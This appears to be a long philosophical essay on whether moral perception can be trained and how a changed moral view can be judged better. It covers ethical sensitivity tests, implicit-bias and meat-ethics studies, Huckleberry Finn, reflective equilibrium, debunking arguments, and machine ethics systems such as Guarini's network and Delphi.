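Wright thinks morally mature people have refined their ordinary senses in the same way, so they need no special moral sense. Joan might then see the woman's posture, grip and expression as a single pattern of discomfort, as a chess master sees a familiar attack. This is plausible, but the studies Wright cites are about chess, birds and X-rays, so they support her conclusion only by analogy. They also suggest perceptual skills can be very narrow. If practice with one pattern does not help with another, learning to notice tired passengers may not help someone notice an unfair pension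 rule.

Some of her evidence also concerns a different kind of skill. In one study, expert golfers putted better when they had only three seconds than when they had unlimited time and concentrated on what they were doing, while novices putted worse. But *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise* (Chudnoff, 2019) distinguishes expertise in forming impressions from expertise in performing actions. The expert golfers may have moved better without seeing anything that the novices missed.

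Practice needs feedback, so the analogy with radiology works best for features that people can check. Joan can ask the woman whether she is uncomfortable, but she cannot learn how much the discomfort matters just by asking.

### What guidance can do

In *Forming Impressions*, Chudnoff argues that explanation can give a novice an expert's intuition but not an expert's perception. Suppose an expert birdwatcher and a novice see the same bird. The expert points out its black head, orange breast and white eye ring, and the novice agrees that it must be an American robin. But it still does not look like a robin to him, as it does to the expert. Now suppose a physicist shows a novice two problems that both involve pulleys. They seem similar to the novice, but the physicist recognizes that they require different principles. Once she explains this, the problems may come to seem different to him too.

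Chudnoff explains the difference by how the mind produces each state. He thinks perceptual experience comes from specialised processes that only training can alter, which takes time. Intuitions, in his view, come from general thinking, which one person can guide another through step by step.

If he is right, moral guidance should affect how people judge cases described to them before it affects what they notice for themselves. A friend could quickly get John to see why it matters that the woman is struggling with her bags, but on the next train no one will point out who is struggling. Similarly, the physics novice has the right intuition about two problems but may have the wrong one about a third.

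Chudnoff uses this idea to defend philosophers' use of intuition. For example, someone who reads Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt in its original context has already read a lecture that prepares her for it, unlike participants in a survey. Chudnoff thinks that if she learns that irrelevant factors influence people's intuitions about the story, she need not suspend judgement, because she knows that her preparation also influenced her intuition.

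A reader of *Forming Impressions* objected that drawing distinctions is no use if the intuitions it starts from are bad. Chudnoff replied that if philosophers have to know that their methods lead towards the truth, it may be enough to know something general, such as that drawing distinctions often helps. That seems fair, but Kripke wrote his first lecture to lead readers towards his own view, and a critic could have prepared them with a different lecture. Readers of both lectures could judge better than readers of only one.

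### Tests of ethical sensitivity

Psychologists have tried to measure directly how well people notice moral issues. James Rest distinguished four components of moral action: moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. He defined moral sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the possible responses to a situation. Jordan reviews tests of moral sensitivity in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (2007). She notes that researchers have mostly studied judgement, although it explains only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.

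Muriel Bebeau and Rest developed one of the oldest tests, the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test. Students observe a professional encounter, imagine themselves as the dentist, and explain what they would recommend and why. Raters then score how well the students recognise issues such as whether the patient understands her condition and whether she can afford a treatment that may not be worth its price. The test is fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.87 between different raters' scores and 0.69 between students' scores on two occasions about two weeks apart.

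Third-year students scored higher than first-year students. Jordan attributes this to dental education, but comparing two year groups cannot rule out other explanations. For example, some of the less sensitive students may have left, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

*Ethical decision making in dental education* compares students' analyses of a case before and after an ethics course. Their average score rose from 54.4 to 67.5 out of 100. The score for the context of the case nearly doubled, from 5.1 to 9.7 out of 20, while the score for the ethical decision itself rose from 16.2 to 18.6 out of 30, which was not a significant change. So the students improved mainly at identifying what was relevant, which is closer to perception than reaching a better verdict is. But students who have learned to consider a patient's wishes, quality of life and circumstances can use these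 as a checklist. This may help them find things they would otherwise have missed, but they may still not notice those things in a busy surgery.

A test for television viewers comes closer to measuring what people notice without prompting. Rebecca Ann Lind and colleagues showed viewers a news story about a hit-and-run accident, then asked open questions that did not steer them towards ethics. On average, viewers mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers had identified, and 1.7 of the 6 groups of people the issues affected. Lind and other colleagues had earlier found that teaching people about media ethics increased their ethical sensitivity.

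Another test uses videos of racial intolerance in professional settings. People who had taken a course on multicultural issues and ethics tended to do better on it, though they may have chosen the course because they already cared about racism. Maxwell and colleagues, writing about a test of ethical sensitivity for teachers, say little is known about how professional training shapes ethical competence.

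These results make it likely that courses help people recognise moral issues in cases like the ones they have studied. People may not notice more issues at work, though, when no one is asking them questions. The tests also tend to reward finding issues, so a student who suspects a problem in every encounter might score well. Including some encounters with no ethical problem would help to identify such students.

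### Training automatic associations

Several teams have tried to change people's automatic responses to members of other races. They usually measure these responses with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. Researchers say a person has an implicit preference for white people if she sorts faster when white faces share a key with good words, and black faces with bad words, than when the pairings are reversed.

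In *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014), Calvin Lai and colleagues found that 8 of 17 methods immediately reduced implicit racial preference. In the most effective, people read a story in which a white man assaults them and a black man rescues them. A second paper also titled *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the effects of these eight methods lasted. It added a sham method, in which people were told how to cheat on the test of preference. The table shows some results from the first of the paper's two studies, with 1,021 students. Each figure is the reduction in preference, in standard deviations, compared with a group that received no training. A negative figure means a stronger preference than in that group.

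| Method | Immediately | At the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the story about the attack | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| Practising the test with admired black people and notorious white people | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Resolving to think "good" on seeing a black face | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Instructions for cheating | 0.90 | −0.16 |

People took the second session about three days later on average, and by then none of the methods had a significant benefit. This study was too small to detect modest effects reliably, so Lai and colleagues ran another with 5,295 students from 17 American universities. All nine methods worked at first, but none still worked several hours to several days later. The methods did not change people's reported racial preferences in either study.

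People who cheated by learning to slow down and speed up at the right moments improved their scores more than anyone else, so a better score immediately after training does not show that a person's associations have changed. Even a lasting change in associations would not be a change in what people notice. Someone could link black faces with good words and still not notice that a black colleague never gets a chance to speak.

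The resolution to think "good" is a direct attempt at something like what DesAutels wants, which is for people to bring their perceptions into line with the commitments they consciously hold. But its failure after a few days is evidence only about a single short session, and a radiologist would not learn much in one afternoon either. Longer training might do better, though the evidence on lasting change is thin. Lai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and others in which only 22 of 585 studies tested for changes that lasted beyond one session. Nine found them, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

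### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Courses can also change opinions and conduct. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a film on the subject. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Singer, famous for his arguments for vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

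In an anonymous survey about a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. According to campus receipts for 495 students, the meat group also bought less meat after the discussion, and the effect seemed to last at least several weeks.

The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), had 730 students. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and students who saw a film with footage from factory farms changed their opinions no more than those who did not. The film may have had a larger effect on what they bought, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, too few to be sure. They also describe a study in which Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects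 of meat on the climate and the health benefits of eating less of it. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat. For the first two studies, it counts only purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks.

| Study | Taught about meat | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020 | 52 before, 45 after | 52 before, 52 after |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023 | 51 before, 42 after | 52 before, 53 after |
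| Jalil and colleagues, 2020 | 58 before, 54 just after | Roughly 65 to 67 throughout |

Jalil's group followed students for a whole academic year, and the effect had disappeared by the end. In the 2020 study, students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group about 10 per cent of those who used it chose a meal without meat. But only 373 students used the voucher, so the result does not rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

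Together, the studies are good evidence that a short period of teaching can change what people think and buy for a while. It is harder to say whether it changes what they perceive. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that students may have changed their beliefs, formed new intentions, or begun to respond differently to food without doing either. The last possibility is the closest to a change in perception, as when a ham sandwich becomes less appealing to a student. The researchers did not measure it separately, but people's opinions about meat predicted their purchases only weakly (the correlation was −0.13, so the two shared less than 2 per cent of their variation).

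This is consistent with a change in how food strikes people, but it does not show that there was one. Many of the students had only a few receipts, so even a strong link between opinion and diet could look weak. To test perception, a researcher could show students a photograph of a canteen some months after the class and ask them to describe it. If those who had studied meat mentioned the animals more often than the others did, without being asked about ethics, that would be much better evidence.

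### Exercises in empathy

Maibom and Furlane propose two exercises, inspired by Gestalt therapy, to bring about gestalt shifts in moral perception. In the first, you imagine dealing with a person or animal in a way that seems morally unimportant. Then you imagine being that person or animal and ask yourself how you experience the encounter and whether you wish it were different. A manager might do this with her habit of answering emails while her staff talk to her. In the second exercise, you imagine a time when someone hurt you by failing in an obligation, and then imagine the same situation without moral significance.

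They think these exercises make people aware of how they tend to see things, which lets them choose to see things differently. The second exercise helps with this because it does the opposite of the first. A person who can only add moral significance to a scene might come to see every late reply as an insult.

Maibom and Furlane do not cite any trials of the exercises. Some of the methods in *Reducing implicit racial preferences* also involved taking other people's perspectives, and these were among the ones that did not work. This is a reason for caution, but it does not refute Maibom and Furlane, because they are not aiming to reduce automatic racial preferences. The manager's exercise would succeed if she looked up from her screen the next time someone came in. To test it, researchers could randomly assign managers to this exercise or an unrelated one, then ask their staff about them some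 months later without revealing who had done which.

### Training that makes people see less

If training can change moral perception, it can presumably change it for the worse. Suppose an army teaches recruits to see the enemy as vermin. Years later, a soldier may still see people as vermin, immediately and without prompting, even in countries where he has never fought. He would show all the signs that his perception had changed, but we would say that the training had corrupted him. It is therefore hard to count a change as a success just because the trainer wanted it, though how to tell an improvement from a mere change is a further question.

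People can lose moral sensitivity without anyone intending it. Jordan describes a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, when the company sold the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank could rupture and catch fire if the car was hit from behind. He reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's lives had kept him awake when he started the job, but that considering them had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process".

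The training in the studies above also reflects particular moral views. The dental test scores students on issues connected with their profession's code of ethics, so students might get no credit for noticing a real problem that the code overlooks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less of it. Their classes moved students towards that view, but similar classes might also promote a worse one.

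Some evidence suggests that the students were not just copying their teachers. In the 2020 study, all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians. In the follow-up, most were not, but the non-vegetarians' students cut their meat purchases about as much as the vegetarians' students did. Students also do not always adopt the conclusion of what they read. In the 2020 study, those who had read an article against spending money on luxuries were less inclined to give luxuries up than those who had read about meat. But the meat classes could still have instilled Rachels's outlook, since the researchers assigned no reading on the other side.

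Radiologists learn their teachers' way of seeing too, and we don't usually worry about it because later tests can show when the teachers are wrong. Observation can also correct some of what the army taught its recruits. If a soldier has learned to see any man in a doorway as a threat, he may aim at a man holding a broom, and a comrade can point out the broom. But if he has also learned that the man's life counts for nothing, looking more closely will not show him that this is false.

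## When a changed moral view is a better one

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He grew up in rural Missouri, where people treat owning slaves like owning anything else, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white.

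Huck believes he has acted weakly and wrongly. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any feeling for another person, such as pity, as opposed to a judgement about what one ought to do. He points out that Huck has several arguments for obeying his conscience and turning Jim in, but none for protecting him. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick, but he does not consider what friends owe each other.

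Following his heart cannot fully explain why Huck did well. In another of Bennett's examples, a mother may do wrong if she gives in to her feelings and keeps her sick child from a doctor because he clings to her and screams. Sticking to one's principles is not always good either. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, praised his officers for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett thinks that Himmler felt sympathy and overrode it for the sake of his principles. Himmler saw this as a triumph of will, whereas Huck thought his own will had failed when he acted on his sympathy.

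Huck's act was better than the alternative because slavery is wrong. But someone can do the right thing by luck. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, imagines Silas, who tries to stop a fight because he has a fetish about pain, comparable to an urge to pop purple balloons. Silas does the right thing but deserves no credit for it. Coetsee argues that Huck deserves credit only if he somehow appreciates the reasons for helping Jim as moral reasons, even though he does not believe they are. A young jazz pianist may similarly feel that one chord should follow another without any belief about why. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck does not believe he should help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this view.

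Coetsee's condition seems right, and whether Huck meets it depends on what made him feel sick. If it was the thought of betraying a man who trusted him, he was responding to something that matters. If he would have felt just as sick about disappointing a slave hunter who had flattered him, his response was less admirable.

Either way, Huck's moral view did not improve. He still thinks he did wrong, and it never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong. He concludes that there is no point in trying to do right and decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time" from then on. Bennett thinks this will work out well as long as Huck's sympathies stay as broad as they are now, but that people also need principles for times when they are angry or selfish. Huck might have found it easy to turn Jim in if they had quarrelled that day.

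Bennett thinks Huck could have kept his principles and revised them in light of his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this in the First World War. He had been an enthusiastic soldier, but his experiences turned him into something close to a pacifist. He wrote that anyone who had seen a man die from poison gas would stop telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

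### Reflective equilibrium

The method of reflective equilibrium is a general way of making such revisions. John Rawls, an American philosopher, described it, and Norman Daniels later developed it. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person might proceed as follows:

1. She collects her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also lets her discard judgements she has little confidence in.
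2. She looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other.
4. She considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what other subjects, such as psychology and economics, imply about them.
5. She continues until her principles and judgements agree, and starts again if a new case or argument upsets the agreement.

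Suppose Ruth believes it is always permissible to let competent adults make a bargain that harms nobody else. She also thinks it would be wrong to let a poor woman sell a kidney to pay her rent. She cannot keep both views as they stand.

Ruth might keep her judgement and change the principle, so that it no longer covers bargains people accept only because they are desperate. But a man might take a dangerous job on a fishing boat because his family is hungry, and the new principle implies that it would be wrong to let him. If Ruth thinks he should be allowed to take the job, she needs another change. She could distinguish selling part of one's body from selling one's labour, but then she has to ask whether that difference matters or just fits her verdicts.

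Ruth might instead keep the original principle and change her judgement. When she asks why the sale seemed wrong, she may realise that she objects to the woman's poverty. Banning the sale would not make the woman richer, so Ruth concludes that letting her sell is permissible. But the principle also seems to permit a man to sell himself into slavery. If Ruth cannot accept that, she will have to amend the principle.

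In what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only tidies up her initial judgements and finds principles to match. He and Daniels preferred the wide version, which includes step 4 and can lead someone to abandon views she started with. Daniels added that background theories should have some support beyond the judgements they are used to defend. If Ruth's only reason for believing that poor people cannot choose freely is that it seems wrong for them to sell their kidneys, this belief adds nothing to her case against the sale.

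### Coherent views with monstrous starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that a person could hold the considered judgement that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions concern how a person arrives at a judgement and do not limit its content, so his method would admit this one. The person might then find principles to fit it and end up with a coherent set of monstrous beliefs.

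Nobody may ever have started from that judgement, but Bennett discusses a real person whose views fitted together all too well. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher and philosopher, held that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Since God is infinitely excellent, he reasoned, any crime against God is infinitely bad, so sinners deserve to suffer for ever. Pity might have made him doubt this, but he held that the saved in heaven will feel none for the damned, because they will know it is not fitting to love those whom God does not love.

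One of several replies described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people should sort good judgements from bad ones during the process, when they have all the arguments in front of them, because sorting them beforehand would require moral or epistemic standards that the process might later overturn. Rechnitzer and Schmidt go further in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* and propose dropping even Rawls's conditions on the initial judgements. The risk of relying on standards that may be overturned is a good reason not to filter judgements in advance, but the process may still leave bad ones in place. The random killer has something to correct his view with if he also believes that pain is bad and that people matter equally, but if all his judgements are of the same kind, he may never find a reason to change any of them.

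Another reply is to compare the killer with a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following proper procedures. We blame the scientist, not the scientific method. But scientists can often show that a colleague is wrong by observing something his theory fails to predict, and it is unclear what would show that Edwards is wrong.

T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, accepts that someone can follow it conscientiously without being justified in believing the principles she arrives at. We can ask where her reasoning differed from ours and whether we still think we made the better choice. This seems to me right about Edwards, but it concedes a good deal to Kelly and McGrath. If a person can reach reflective equilibrium without being justified, reaching it is not enough to show that her view has improved.

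### Debunking arguments

Knowing where a moral judgement came from might help us assess it. Singer (2005) argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* that if our common moral intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it is not clear why they should carry any weight. His main example contrasts pushing a man off a footbridge with diverting a trolley with a switch. For millions of years our ancestors could kill each other by pushing, whereas switches are recent, so evolution could have given people an aversion only to pushing. Joshua Greene and his colleagues found in 2001 that areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge.

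Singer and Greene's argument can be set out like this:

1. People judge that pushing the man is wrong and that throwing the switch is not.
2. They judge the cases differently mainly because pushing involves physical force.
3. Whether an act involves physical force is, in itself, morally irrelevant.
4. A judgement that depends mainly on a morally irrelevant feature deserves less weight.
5. So the judgement that pushing is wrong deserves less weight.

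*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) mainly disputes the claim that brain research discredits verdicts like the one against pushing without discrediting utilitarian ones. Berker presents a dilemma for those who make this claim. They may argue that a judgement is unreliable because it is emotional or evolved, but that does not follow. Or they may argue that the judgement responds to something irrelevant, as in premise 3, but that premise is itself a moral intuition, and no brain scan could establish it.

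Berker seems right about the scans, but the argument can work without them. Almost everyone agrees that it does not matter in itself whether a killer uses his hands or a machine. If experiments showed that people's verdicts depended on this difference, they would have reason, by their own standards, to reconsider those verdicts. Premise 3 would still be an intuition, but a much less controversial one than the verdicts in dispute.

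Even then, the argument would not settle which verdict to change. Someone who decides that the two cases are alike might conclude that pushing the man is permissible, as Singer does, or that throwing the switch is wrong, as Thomson did when she came to accept Foot's principle.

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) attacks premise 2. According to May, experiments suggest that people respond less to pushing as such than to pushing someone on purpose, as a means to an end. He cites an analysis of over 100 studies, with more than 24,000 participants, which found a small but real tendency to judge harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect. Utilitarians think this distinction is irrelevant too, but here many people disagree, so a utilitarian who simply assumed its irrelevance would be begging the question.

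May thinks most sweeping attacks on moral judgement fail for a similar reason. Clearly irrelevant influences, such as a bad smell, have little effect on people's judgements, while those with a large effect, such as concern about harm or fairness, are usually relevant. Our moral values may have evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, but a person who condemns a theft is responding to its unfairness, not to its effect on her chances of having descendants.

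Greene also argues that automatic moral reactions are unreliable for problems with which people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. May replies that people's intuitions change as they learn. But people may still be wrong about something they have not yet experienced. This version of the argument therefore seems stronger than the one about physical force, although critics of intuition would have to show which problems are unfamiliar in this sense.

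May accepts that narrower arguments can succeed. If people objected to harming pets but not to factory farming mainly because pets are cute, they would have reason to change one of those views. He doubts there is enough evidence yet for this conclusion.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can accept all this, because considering psychology is part of step 4. Singer complains that a method that can absorb every objection this way is "close to vacuous". Scanlon replies that the method still forbids us to declare any class of judgements justified, or to exclude one, before we start.

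### Emotion and moral conversion

People do not always change their moral views through argument. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that capital punishment was sometimes justified because it served the progress of society. Then he saw an execution in Paris. He later wrote that when he saw the head part from the body and heard them both thump into the box, he understood that no theory of progress could justify the act.

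Hutton calls this a moral conversion, meaning that an experience led Tolstoy to a moral belief that conflicted with those he already had. Hutton argues that attention cannot explain the change. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads and that heads fall. If a friend had mentioned these facts in a debate about progress, Tolstoy would not have thought they refuted his view. So noticing them vividly should have left him believing the execution was a sad necessity. Hutton thinks Tolstoy's horror presented the execution as wrong, and that Tolstoy revised his theory to fit.

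May gives emotion a smaller role. He imagines coming to believe that his country should take in Syrian refugees after watching a video about them. The video makes him feel compassion, which draws his attention to suffering he had not fully recognised. On this view, emotion changes moral beliefs by changing what people notice and infer, just as surprise at a mathematical result can make someone check the proof.

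May could say that Tolstoy had known about executions only as a statistic and had never weighed what they involved against the benefits he expected from them. Hutton's argument works only if Tolstoy had already taken the horror of the guillotine into account, and Tolstoy's memoir does not establish that he had. But May's explanation requires that Tolstoy already held some belief that made the suffering count so heavily. If his considered view was that progress outweighs any amount of suffering, Hutton's explanation is better.

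Huck's case fits Hutton's view less neatly than Hutton suggests. Hutton says that Huck feels guilty at the prospect of turning Jim in. But in the passages Bennett quotes, Huck is so miserable at the thought of having helped Jim escape that he nearly wishes he were dead. He says only afterwards that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So he had strong feelings on both sides, and he could not have used their strength to decide which to trust.

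An emotion can also change someone's moral view for the worse. A man who sees an atrocity may come to hate the whole nation it was committed for, and Hutton accepts that some people's upbringing leads them to condemn harmless sexual preferences. But he argues that unreliable emotions can still produce reliable beliefs if people attend to reasons for doubting those emotions. Suppose 60 of someone's 100 moral emotions fit the situation and 40 do not. If she finds reason to doubt 36 of the unfitting emotions and 6 of the fitting ones, and sets those aside, then 54 of the 58 she still relies on are fitting, or about 93 per cent.

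This works only if she can recognise good reasons for doubt. Huck would have counted his belief that Jim was stolen property as an excellent reason to distrust his sympathy. If he had been more careful about trusting his emotions, he might have turned Jim in.

### Experiments on changing moral views

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Horne, Powell and Hummel gave people a dilemma in which almost everyone rejects the act that would do the most good. Rejecting it conflicts with a utilitarian principle that the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted at least several hours. They apparently did what step 3 of reflective equilibrium describes. But a utilitarian would say that they revised the wrong belief, and several hours is not long for a change of moral outlook.

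Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, found less change in people's views when they had already made a decision. Participants chose between two options in a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons were slightly more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their original answer. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice as better than reasons against it. These results are compatible with those of Horne's group, since people may find it easier to become less confident in a general principle than to reverse a decision they have just made.

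In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tried a method that Rawls made famous when he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which person in a dilemma they would be, then judged an ordinary version of the dilemma. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, this exercise made participants more likely to favour the greater good, including when they chose which charity would get a real donation.

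Imagining that one could be any of the people affected makes it harder to favour oneself, which is an advantage, but it also makes certain answers more likely. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of six people, five of whom will die unless the sixth is killed. Their chance of surviving is five in six if the killing takes place and one in six if it does not, so a self-interested person would choose the killing. But if the killing is wrong because the sixth person has a right not to be used in this way, it is not obvious why the odds should settle the matter.

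### Tests of improvement

We often say that a new moral view is better because the person who holds it knows more. This is a good test when the old view depended on a mistake of fact. If Huck had believed that Miss Watson would treat Jim kindly, and then learned that she planned to sell him away from his family, he would have been right to take that into account. But the test doesn't help with Himmler, who knew very well what was happening in his camps. More information can even mislead people if it concerns only part of the situation. Bennett thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw the war's worst moments should not have let them make him a pacifist.

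Surviving reflection rules out whims and obvious confusions, but it isn't enough to show that a view is better. Edwards's view of hell survived a great deal of reflection. Stanley's results suggest that people may also keep a view because they judge the arguments against it unfairly. In Huck's case, reflection made things worse. When Jim said that he would steal his own children out of slavery if he had to, Huck was horrified and decided that this was what came of his "not thinking". The more he thought about it within the morality he had learned, the more reasons he found to turn Jim in.

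Removing a known bias is more promising because people can often do it without agreeing on the right answer. If a teacher discovers that she gives lower marks for untidy handwriting, she can have the essays typed. But this doesn't always bring her closer to the truth. Suppose she has also been giving one untidy pupil extra marks because she likes his parents, and the two biases cancel out. If she corrects only the first, his mark will be less accurate than before. People also have to decide what counts as a bias, which is where Berker's point applies. Rawls wanted to set aside judgements that are heavily bound up with one's own interests. Kelly and McGrath object to this, as Edward (2022) notes in a reply to them, *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*. Jim has an enormous interest in whether he should be free, and it would be absurd to discount his judgement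 for that reason.

That suggests asking the people affected. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did this when they studied social disadvantage, and they revised their theory after interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. Huck worries about what he owes Miss Watson but not about what Jim could reasonably demand of him, and talking to Jim about it might have changed his view. Yet Miss Watson is affected too, and she would want Jim back. To discount her objection, we have to judge that she has no right to own him, which Huck has not seen. Some of those affected may also have learned to expect too little, and others, such as infants and animals, cannot tell us what they think.

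No test works without some moral judgement about which facts, influences or people matter, so none of them solves the calibration problem. They can still give us reasons to prefer one view to another. The students whom a class turned against factory-farmed meat, for example, knew more than before. Any bias they had was probably in favour of the meat they enjoyed eating, so correcting it would not lead them back to their old view. But the animals could not be consulted, and because the assigned reading was all on one side, we do not know whether the students would have kept their new view after reading a good reply.

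## Building human moral intuitions into machines

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make or respect moral judgements. Engineers can write moral principles into a machine, or they can have it learn the pattern from many cases that people have judged.

One advantage of principles is that anyone can read them and object. But they conflict, and the engineers have to decide which should take priority. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people. The machine must also identify which principles are relevant to a situation, which is the framing problem DesAutels described.

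Learning from judged cases avoids the need for a list of principles, but it relies on three assumptions:

1. People's judgements about the cases are mostly right.
2. Training preserves what made them right.
3. What the machine learns extends to new cases.

A machine trained on the moral verdicts of Huck Finn's neighbours in Missouri could learn them perfectly and classify helping Jim escape slavery as theft. Asking more people corrects only the errors that differ from one person to the next. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But a majority vote won't correct a prejudice that all three grew up with.

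A machine trained on correct moral verdicts may still learn the wrong rule. If most of the wrong acts in its training cases involve strangers, it may learn to condemn dealings with strangers. A machine that handles everyday cases well may also fail when familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination.

### Early systems

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, combined the two routes by building systems that extracted a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases. Their website, Machine Ethics, dates MedEthEx, a medical ethics system, to 2006 and its successor, GenEth, to 2012–14. A nurse might use such a principle to decide when to question a patient's refusal of treatment, for example, and the ethicists could check whether they agreed with the principle. But Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, notes that the early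 medical principle covered only a very limited range of cases.

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists do not yet agree. This restriction makes the machine's verdicts more likely to be right, although ethicists can agree on a mistake. It also excludes many of the cases where people would most like help.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy believes that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them, a view called particularism. He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini investigated this idea by training a small network on moral cases and examining what it had learned.

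In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini added details drawn from six motives, such as self-defence or revenge, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people. The network received each case one phrase at a time. It had 24 units that combined the phrases, and another 24 that held a copy of the previous step, so that it could relate "kills" to "Jill". The target output was 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

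Some of the cases imitate another of Thomson's thought experiments. You wake to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who needs them for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this to pregnancy after rape, and argues that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion is permissible in that case too. Guarini trained the network to label cases as permissible when someone is allowed to die so that another person can escape an imposed burden, and as impermissible when someone is killed for the same purpose. In testing, it labeled all 33 cases of each kind this way.

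Two cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die form a contrasting pair. Anyone who judges them differently must either hold that this difference matters or change one of the judgments. In earlier work, Guarini considered using such pairs to test and revise how a network classifies cases. Thomson's comparison persuaded some people to change their minds about abortion in a similar way.

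Guarini also looked at the pattern of activity that each case produced inside the network. By one measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's final output was "impermissible". He suggests that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour, with the escape carrying more weight inside the network and the killing carrying more at the final step. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, the output was "permissible".

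He concludes that the network's behaviour makes most sense in terms of contributory standards. Under these principles, a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, though its weight may vary and other features may outweigh it. For instance, killing in self-defence may be permissible even though the killing still counts against it. If he is right, a network can follow principles that nobody wrote into it, so its success does not support Dancy's view that moral judgement can do without principles.

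This is a reasonable reading of the network, but we can learn less from it about morality. Guarini accepts that another measure of distance might give different results. More importantly, he trained the network on verdicts that may already have followed such standards, which would explain why the network reflects them. The test cases also reused the same few phrases, so we can infer little from the results about how far such learning extends. As Guarini (2013) notes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, the network also cannot give reasons for its classifications.

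### Delphi

A much larger system, Delphi, accepts descriptions of situations in ordinary English. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) first described it, and the 2025 paper is the journal version. Its developers started with a language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from existing datasets, which researchers had built by paying people online to judge short descriptions. Most of these people were educated white Americans.

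Delphi's answers often change sensibly with the details. It outputs "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which an added detail changed how people judged an act. Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

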